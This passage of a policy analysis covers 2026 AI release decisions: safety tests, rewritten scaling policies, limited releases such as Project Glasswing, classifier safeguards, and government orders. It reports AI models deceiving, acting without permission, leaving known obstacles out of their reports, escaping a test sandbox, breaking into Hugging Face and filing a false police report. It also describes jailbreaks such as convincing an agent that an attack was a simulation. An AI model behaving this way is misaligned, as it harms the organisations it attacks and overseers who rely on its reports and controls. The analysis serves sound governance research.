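| GPT-6 Astra | Critical cyber ability | Released from September 3, with stronger safeguards |
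| GPT-6.1 Astra | Less laziness than before, but more deception and more acting without permission | Withheld on September 28 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Similar to GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests, but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work | Released on November 17 |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of long professional tasks, at under a third of the cost. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold for speeding up AI research. OpenAI expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour, tightened containment during internal training and limited the version that refuses fewer hacking requests to a smaller group of approved users. It also found that both 6.2 models had become easier to trick into answering dangerous requests, and adjusted their refusals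 in response.

It is much less clear how OpenAI corrected the faults of GPT-6.1 Astra. The highlights of the system card compare GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model on sale, rather than with GPT-6.1 Astra, which was withheld. They suggest that GPT-6.2 Astra roughly returned to GPT-6 Astra's standard on most tests. But GPT-6.1 Astra failed partly because of how it reported on its work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was still worse than GPT-6 Astra in one aspect of that reporting. OpenAI may have had good reasons to consider the remaining fault minor. It should publish all three models' scores on the same tests and the score needed to pass.

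Tests become less reliable if engineers keep retraining a rejected model until it passes, though a single rejection is no cause for alarm. Suppose the tests catch an unsafe model 80% of the time. If a developer trains five unsafe versions and tests each one independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Retraining may also teach the model to do well on those particular tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere, so developers should add new tests that the model's trainers haven't seen.

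### Developers can rewrite their own rules

At nearly every step, the company that wants to sell the model writes the rule, gathers the evidence and judges whether it is sufficient. The company can also change the rule, sometimes just as it is about to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only insiders who were both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic called the revision minor, and stopping a skilled insider is difficult, but loosening a standard in the month it first applies does little to reassure people outside the company.

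Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 24, 2026, was a much larger change. Under the original policy's if-then commitments, once a model reached a certain level of ability, Anthropic had to introduce specified safeguards before continuing. The requirements for the highest levels were still largely undefined.

The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets further goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It describes these goals as public but not binding, and will grade itself on them. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report, which must explain what its models can do, how they could cause harm, what protects against that harm and how much risk remains. The report must also disclose where Anthropic's own measures fall short of what it recommends for the industry.

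Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. The thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected, for example in biology. Governments had acted slowly, though Anthropic had hoped that dangerous abilities would prompt them to require safeguards from everyone. A single company might also be unable to meet the requirements at the highest levels. Anthropic cited RAND, which considers its top security standard "currently not possible" and thinks that reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have gone against the policy's purpose.

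The first reason is good, because if nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a line, a report on the whole risk is more informative than a yes or no. The reason about impossible safeguards is less convincing. Under the original logic, a developer that couldn't build the necessary safeguards would have to stop, and the promise was valuable because it would apply even when stopping was expensive. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, as any company is, but the new version gives up part of the obligation to do so. Anthropic's best defence is that a pause by one company might achieve little if others carried on.

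Risk Reports can replace some of that obligation if outsiders examine them closely. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires independent review in certain circumstances and gives the reviewers access to all or nearly all of the text that Anthropic removes from the public version. When the policy came out, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, though the company was already running trials.

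Some rewriting of these frameworks is unavoidable, since companies wrote the first ones when AI systems were mostly chatbots. OpenAI also needs new rules for models that have reached thresholds it once treated as distant, and it acknowledged in August that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. But rewriting matters more now that laws in several places require developers to publish such frameworks. If the law mainly holds a company to its own published rules, the company can reduce its legal duties by editing those rules.

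A developer could reduce this conflict of interest by applying rule changes only to models it has not yet begun to test, or by letting an independent body reject the changes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. It could stop a company from quietly relaxing its rules before a launch, but only if the three founders can't overrule it when one of their own models fails.

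## What has limited release achieved, and what does it cost?

A developer that doubts whether a model is safe enough for everyone can limit its release by publishing a weaker version first, admitting only users it has vetted, or selling the model to the public with certain abilities blocked. OpenAI tried the first approach in 2019. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used the other two, mainly because their models had become worryingly good at hacking. They hoped to give the people who repair software a head start over the people who attack it.

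### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly convincing English. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published a small version with 124 million weights and held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the full model to write fake news articles, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. It released a larger version in May, a still larger one in August, and the full model in November.

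Meanwhile, OpenAI watched how people used the smaller versions and worked with outside researchers. Cornell University researchers found that readers rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely above the 6.72 for the next largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. But OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It could hardly have contained the technology much longer anyway, because two recent Brown University graduates had published their own imitation of the full model in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

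GPT-2 now looks almost harmless. Its full release had no dramatic consequences, and people can run far better models on a phone. AI-written spam and fake articles did become common later, so OpenAI correctly predicted the type of harm but underestimated how capable a model had to be to cause much of it. OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the release because it was publishing the model's weights, whereas the restricted models of 2026 stay on their developers' servers.

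### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

During training, early signs suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be far more capable than Anthropic's previous models. Anthropic was worried enough to hold a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use the model widely, which it had never done before. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the reviewers wanted assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. The model passed, and staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. One day is short for such a review, and Anthropic admits that it found some problems in its safety processes only after it had begun using the model.

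Further tests showed that Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks, called exploits, without human help. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes one experiment with flaws in the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had produced only two in several hundred attempts.

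It also found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that let anyone crash a server by sending it a few pieces of data. Anthropic said the flaw was 27 years old, and Willison found a recent fix in the public code among lines of about that age.

On April 7 Anthropic announced that it would give the model to selected organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing, rather than put it on general sale. The partners included Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It mostly chose organisations that maintain software many others depend on. If Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits, so a few dozen partners can protect many people outside their own organisations.

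Anthropic says in a footnote that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to limit the release. Under that policy, it assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment did not cover hacking, the ability that led Anthropic to keep the model off the market. Anthropic deserves credit for doing more than its policy required, but the policy would also have allowed it to sell the model to everyone.

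### A complaint about the risk report

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a discussion of the risks when it publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than its earlier ones. Anthropic published one on April 7. Critics complained that this was late, because some launch partners had already been using the model for weeks. Anthropic seemed to count giving access to about 40 more organisations as a public deployment, but not the launch partners' earlier access.

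The critics also pointed to a 30-day deadline for internal deployments that posed significant risks beyond those of the company's public models. Staff began using Mythos Preview 42 days before April 7.

Others replied that "public deployment" naturally means access for ordinary members of the public, who did not get the model in April either. On this reading, the policy did not yet require the discussion, so it was not late. Whether the 30-day deadline applied depends on the meaning of "significant". Anthropic could argue that it never applied, because the company rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for its previous models.

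The policy's wording allows both readings. A few weeks' delay probably did little harm, but the launch partners run much of the internet, so a misaligned model could have done more damage in their systems than almost anywhere else. The policy should have made clear whether selected outside users count as the public.

### Fable and Mythos: one model in two forms

On May 22, Anthropic wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its first progress report, that no company had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely, but it released one eighteen days later. Axios notes in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that the whole change of position took less than three months.

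Anthropic offered the same weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 went to vetted partners without some of the safeguards. Separate programs called classifiers check each request to Fable for signs of hacking, dangerous biology or chemistry, attempts to copy the model by distillation, or work on rival frontier models. If a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the app notifies the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports that Fable was therefore about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, but close to Mythos at most other tasks.

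Anthropic had some evidence that the classifiers would withstand attacks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. Anthropic called its cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult to break, though not impossible. The release also had commercial value. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security that the motive was partly "competitive, plain and simple".

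This arrangement has drawbacks for ordinary users. The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but Anthropic had tuned them to block too much rather than too little. In *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted*, Jacobs reports that the company's head of product management acknowledged that harmless questions would go to the older model. Anthropic also began keeping users' data for 30 days to help it detect new kinds of attack. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* notes that customers in regulated industries often need to opt out of such storage.

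One safeguard initially made Fable less helpful, without notifying the user, when it detected that someone was building a competing frontier model. Within two days of the release, Anthropic replaced this with openly switching to an Opus model, as it did elsewhere. This was an improvement because users may rely on an answer if they don't know it was deliberately made worse.

A government order forced Anthropic to suspend both models in June. Anthropic later restored them and has since relaxed the safeguards in stages. Version 5.2 came out on November 9, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before and that most of the requests no longer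 blocked were harmless ones the older classifiers had wrongly stopped.

Access to Mythos has widened too. Organisations can now apply through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Business customers outside these programmes can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. This is a sensible compromise, since customers get the repairs without getting a general-purpose hacking tool.

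Mythos is no longer much more capable than the models Anthropic sells to everyone. In a test with 1,829 known flaws, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, compared with 81.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. According to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026), the two performed about equally in Anthropic's other tests. Vetted users now mainly get permission to use abilities that the public models also have but that safeguards usually block.

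### OpenAI checks identities

A week after Project Glasswing began, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber for defenders. This version of an existing model refuses fewer security tasks and can analyse a program without its source code. OpenAI rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by checking their identity and other signs of trustworthiness, automatically where possible.

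OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three levels the programme had by May with a published flaw in some widely used web software. A defender may want a working exploit to check that a repair blocks it. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write one and offers safer help, such as a program that looks for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, the same model writes the exploit but won't run it against a live system. GPT-5.5-Cyber will run it, because this version is for people whose customers hire them to attack the customers' own systems. OpenAI expected GPT-5.5-Cyber to be less restrictive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable.

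Identity checks work best as a deterrent, since a user with a verified name has more to lose from misusing a model. They don't show what a user will do, so OpenAI also monitors for misuse, requires stronger protection for accounts with access to the most permissive models, and may limit access for customers who want it to keep no record of their requests.

### Restricting a model for biology

OpenAI used a stricter version of the same idea for GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery launched on April 16. The first customers included Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute. To get access, organisations must be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have rules against misuse and let only approved staff use the model. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that more than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls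 on the biological data that developers use for training, because models could help people design dangerous pathogens.

At first only American organisations could apply for access to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide on September 11, in an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Buying a subscription still isn't enough for scientists to get the model, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

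The head-start argument is much weaker in biology. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices within days, but nobody can protect people against a new pathogen that quickly. If a model could help someone create one, a few months of restricted access would not remove the danger. The restriction would have to last until other defences were ready, such as faster vaccines or better screening of DNA orders, so how well users are vetted matters more than how long wider release is delayed.

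### Google's thirteen days

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30 but released it only to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts. Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* reports that Google wanted feedback from testers first and had volunteered to give the US government early access. One tester used Argon to find a flaw in hospital software that exposed personal information and that other advanced models had missed.

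*Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced on October 13 that developers, businesses and consumers could now use the model, though Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that consumers needed a paid subscription. Members of Google's Fairwind programme, which includes governments and security specialists, can use Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions. The News International's *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that Google plans to admit hundreds more participants.

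Thirteen days is too short to give defenders much of a head start. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found in open-source software took two weeks to repair on average, and users then had to install the updates. The delay may still have helped Google find faults in the model or its safeguards. The lasting benefit for defenders is the less restricted version that Fairwind members can still use.

| Programme | Who can join | What they get | Latest position |
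|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing and Anthropic's verification programmes | Organisations that Anthropic vets | Mythos, without some of Fable's safeguards | Mythos 5.2 restricted; Fable 5.2 on general sale |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals and teams that verify their identity and defensive purpose | Fewer refusals, with the most permissive models at the highest level | Open to applicants; ordinary versions on general sale |
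| OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind | Research organisations that meet rules on purpose, oversight and security | A specialised biology model | Open to eligible organisations worldwide |
| Google's Fairwind | Governments and vetted defenders | Argon without its cybersecurity restrictions | Growing; ordinary Argon on general sale since October 13 |

### Finding flaws was easier than repairing them

By May 22, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Anthropic did not report how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed.

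It reported that Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, which volunteers often maintain, and flagged 6,202 possible flaws as serious. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 of those were serious. If the same share of the rest were serious, the full list would contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws. Anthropic had reported 530 to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75, or about 14%.

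Timing is part of the explanation, since maintainers usually have 90 days before the finder publishes a flaw, and Anthropic had sent many of its reports only recently. Anthropic may also have missed some repairs that nobody announced. But Glasswing also gave defenders more repairs than they had people to make. Several maintainers told the company that they could not keep up, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-generated reports before Glasswing began.

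In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of repairs strange and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Secrecy is reasonable for unrepaired flaws because attackers could use the details, but there is much less reason for it once users have installed a repair.

Anthropic has since published a ledger, but it is hard to check. VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, examined the ledger after five months. Anthropic claimed 421 repaired findings, but the main list contained only 82 entries from the standard public catalogue and 77 from the one run by GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Other lists in the ledger had different totals. Some repairs never get a catalogue entry, so the claim may still be right. VulnCheck suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and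 had not reviewed it properly.

Defenders might also have found many of these flaws without a restricted model. In three weeks, companies used Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix over 2,100 flaws in their own code. By mid-April, OpenAI's security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 serious flaws. Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

The evidence for a difference is stronger for exploiting flaws. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 10.75 in a test of attacks on part of the Chrome browser, while Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.44. AISI found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Restricting exploits makes more sense than restricting searches for flaws, because attackers need a working exploit, while defenders can often repair a flaw without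 one.

### How much time did defenders gain?

Fable 5 went on sale nine weeks after Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which is less than the 90 days usually allowed for repairing a reported flaw. If a partner had reported a flaw on April 7, the repair deadline would have been July 6, almost a month after Fable's release. But Fable's classifiers blocked most hacking requests, so attackers did not get the full abilities of Mythos in June.

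OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached its first outside users on September 3, almost five months after the Glasswing announcement. The model had met OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking ability. Five months is therefore a generous estimate of how long Anthropic's partners had before a rival released a comparable model. GPT-6 Astra refused advanced hacking tasks, which extended the head start for as long as the refusals held.

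Defenders need a head start with each new model, and time to act on what it finds. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox. Yet by Mozilla's measures, Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much as Mythos 5.1.

### Unauthorised users got in on the first day

A small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's habits that hackers had obtained from Mercor, an AI training startup. Two weeks later, the group was still using the model. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), the group did not use it for cybersecurity.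 Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

The group seems to have just been curious, but a criminal with the same contact could also have got in. Anthropic could close the gap once it knew about it, but the two weeks of access are more worrying because a restricted release depends on the developer knowing who is using the model.

Wider access makes such leaks more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 0.5% chance per month of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak in a month is then about 22% with 50 organisations and about 63% with 200. A developer that admits more defenders therefore needs better monitoring.

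Criminals don't always need a restricted model. Mediasat reports that in August, hackers used the coding agent Cursor to attack seven companies after convincing it that a break-in was only a simulation. Vetting users also doesn't stop a model from overstepping its limits on its own. Anthropic tested its models on more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weak sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5, which trusted partners had been using since June, used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, although it also suspected more often that it was being tested.

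### Who was left out

Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group had access to Mythos Preview before CISA, the US agency that helps defend civilian networks, did. Most of the early partners were large technology companies that already had strong security teams. Boehm argued that when only 200 organisations have a capability, "it barely moves the needle" for the industry as a whole.

When Anthropic's partners repair flaws in their software, as with Firefox, they protect everyone who uses it, but those repairs don't help a hospital that has set up its own network badly or written its own booking program. In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They came from sectors such as power, water, healthcare and communications, according to a summary in Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. The expansion partly addresses this gap, though a small clinic still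 has to wait for a public product or hire someone with access.

Selective access also lets a private company decide which businesses get a valuable tool first. OpenAI's published criteria are fairer in this respect, but they admit more people the company knows less well. A developer could combine the two approaches by reserving the most dangerous functions for a few specialists and giving everyone else a tool that finds flaws in their own code and suggests fixes. Anthropic now offers such a tool to its business customers.

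Another objection is that withholding a model is good advertising. Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move", and Willison agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to attract attention. OpenAI faced the same suspicion over GPT-2 in 2019. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the company, and Willison thought Anthropic's was, partly because experienced maintainers had independently noticed that AI-generated reports of flaws had suddenly improved. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic could point to specific flaws that other people had confirmed and repaired.

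The most serious drawback of limited release is that it can deny defenders help during an attack. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's staff turned to an open-weight Chinese model because other models, which had safeguards meant to stop hackers, refused to help. To investigate an attack, a defender may have to show a model the attacker's code and ask how it works, and a classifier can mistake this for a request from the attacker.

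Trusted access can solve this problem only for defenders who are approved before an attack. A company under attack can't wait several days for approval, and many small companies won't apply in advance because they don't expect to be attacked. Developers could offer emergency access within an hour, limited to analysing evidence that the victim supplies. Until they do, an open-weight model on a company's own computers is a reasonable backup, since no one else can refuse the company's requests or switch the model off.

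## What part do governments play in release decisions?

Governments mostly influence releases by testing models that developers volunteer and by requiring developers to publish information. The US government went further on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. It ordered the company to stop foreigners from using the model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. No federal statute, however, gives American officials a general power to approve or forbid the release of an AI model.

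### A voluntary review before release

The Trump administration had mostly opposed AI regulation until Anthropic announced in April that it was holding back Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the White House planned an executive order for May but called off the signing because the president worried about losing America's lead over China. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave officials up to 30 days to examine a model, down from up to 90 in the draft.

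Under the final text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The review would therefore come before even a restricted release through a programme like Project Glasswing, though news reports usually described it as a review before public release.

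A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but generally needs authority from Congress to impose new duties on companies. The scheme therefore depends on companies volunteering, and the order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies had 60 days to design the scheme, so no procedure was in place when officials intervened in two releases later that month.

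### Why Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a letter from the Commerce Department required the company to cut off access to two models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all users.

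The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. Anthropic says the letter gave no details, but that officials seemed to have learned of a jailbreak that amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. US officials and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

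David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave a much more serious account of the jailbreak, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, showed that the jailbreak could help make a cyberweapon work. Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and by his account Anthropic refused.

Both accounts may be partly true, because a list of flaws in a program helps both people repairing it and people attacking it. But if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, as Anthropic says, switching off Fable alone did little to protect anyone. Outsiders can't judge the two accounts without seeing the demonstration.

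### Was the order lawful?

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) names the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely source of authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. They take effect at once, without the public consultation that a new regulation normally requires. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.

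Export controls fit a model's weights best, but Fable's customers never receive the weights. Some of its answers might count as controlled technology if they would help someone build a cyberweapon. That is a weak reason to block a foreign student who wants help with an essay, unless the filters can't tell the two kinds of request apart. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, adds that export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they don't already cover it. The order could also have locked out some of the Anthropic researchers best able to fix the jailbreak.

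Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. The Commerce Department withdrew the order after 18 days, which left its legality unsettled.

### Restoring Mythos and limiting GPT-5.6

On June 26 Anthropic said the government had allowed it to give Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026), Commerce ended the restrictions on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials trusted its users more than Fable 5's filters.

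Also on June 26, OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, OpenAI gave the model to a small group of vetted partners and shared their details with the authorities. Sam Altman had told staff a day earlier that the government would approve access customer by customer. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to release the model more broadly within weeks.

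Officials made a request of OpenAI without citing any power to compel it. But they had just switched off a rival's best product, which gave OpenAI an obvious reason to agree.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Executive order on reviewing models | The president's authority over federal agencies | A voluntary scheme, ready in August |
| June 12 | Order to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Probably the Export Control Reform Act | Anthropic disabled both models for everyone |
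| June 26 | Limited launch of GPT-5.6 | A government request | Access for vetted partners whose details officials received |
| June 26 | Partial return of Mythos 5 | Permission from the government | Access for some American organisations |
| June 30 | End of the June 12 order | Commerce's own decision | Restrictions lifted on both models |

### An unpublished procedure

On August 4 officials presented the finished review framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Those present agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration decided not to publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that it was still secret.

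According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and log who used it. Officials want a version close to the one the public will get. This makes the tests more relevant, but it also means they happen late, when changing the model is expensive and a launch date may already be set.

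The framework excludes open-weight models, the only releases that nobody can reverse. One developer could therefore submit a model that it can switch off at any time, while another publishes the weights of a similarly capable model without review.

After the summer's escapes, the White House turned to company controls. On September 29, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a one-page accord. They promised controls to stop models from hacking or reaching systems unexpectedly, an internal team to check those controls, outside auditors, and an independent board committee to make sure faults are fixed. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding".

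The companies have since accepted deadlines. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports, quoting a White House statement, that after a meeting on December 3 they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027. A deadline makes it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but it doesn't create a penalty for breaking it.

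Trump also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after the administration's current term for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says it has 120 days from October 4 to report, which gives it until the beginning of February. Its first action, on October 10, was to tell companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the directive to an Anthropic model that submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing between May and August. According to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, Anthropic disclosed days before the directive that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a made-up report of a murder, and that the company had taken more than two months to tell the police.

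The task force warned that a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the task force as still considering mandatory reporting a week later, so TRT Haber seems premature in treating the directive as the start of mandatory accountability.

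None of these measures gives officials a standing power to stop a release. But Commerce could still send another letter like the one it sent on June 12, and every American developer now has to plan for that.

### What government testers may examine

The main American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release and test them in classified settings. Developers often give it versions with reduced safeguards or none. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased.

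CAISI can't veto a release. The agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that the centre has no permanent legal standing. CAISI can tell the developer what it found, and experts from other agencies may take part in the tests, so a bad result could lead another part of the government to act.

Britain's AISI is in a similar position. It is a research body inside a government department, not a regulator, and it relies on developers for access. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale despite AISI's unfavourable findings. The European Commission also had to negotiate for access to Mythos. PPC Land (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on June 1, about two months after American companies began using the model.

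A developer may share more with testers who can't punish it. But the developer can also stop sharing when a result threatens a launch, which is when the public most needs the testers.

### What the law requires in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. If they change the framework materially, they have 30 days to publish the new version and their reasons. A company can still relax a rule in its framework before a launch, but the publication requirement makes this harder to do quietly.

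The rules partly cover a developer's internal use of its own models. The framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, and the developer must regularly send a summary of those risks to the state's emergency services office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* reflects the limits of this duty. Its procedures cover externally deployed models, but extend to internal deployment only "in some cases", for the risk that a model evades its overseers.

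California's SB 53 does not let anyone forbid a release. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company valued at over $1 trillion. The law mainly gives outsiders a published promise against which to judge the company.

The state also requires reports of critical safety incidents, but defines them narrowly. Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries or catastrophes, and OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one event. The attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that threshold. It might have qualified under another part of the state's definition, which covers models that deceive their developer to evade its controls, but only if the deception also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a lawyer could argue either way.

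OpenAI itself has proposed a simpler rule. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wants companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models have bypassed during development or testing, if the models got into its protected systems or confidential information. Under this rule, Hugging Face would have been entitled to a warning whatever the size of its losses, though OpenAI could not have sent one until it knew what its agents were doing.

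### New York and the European Union

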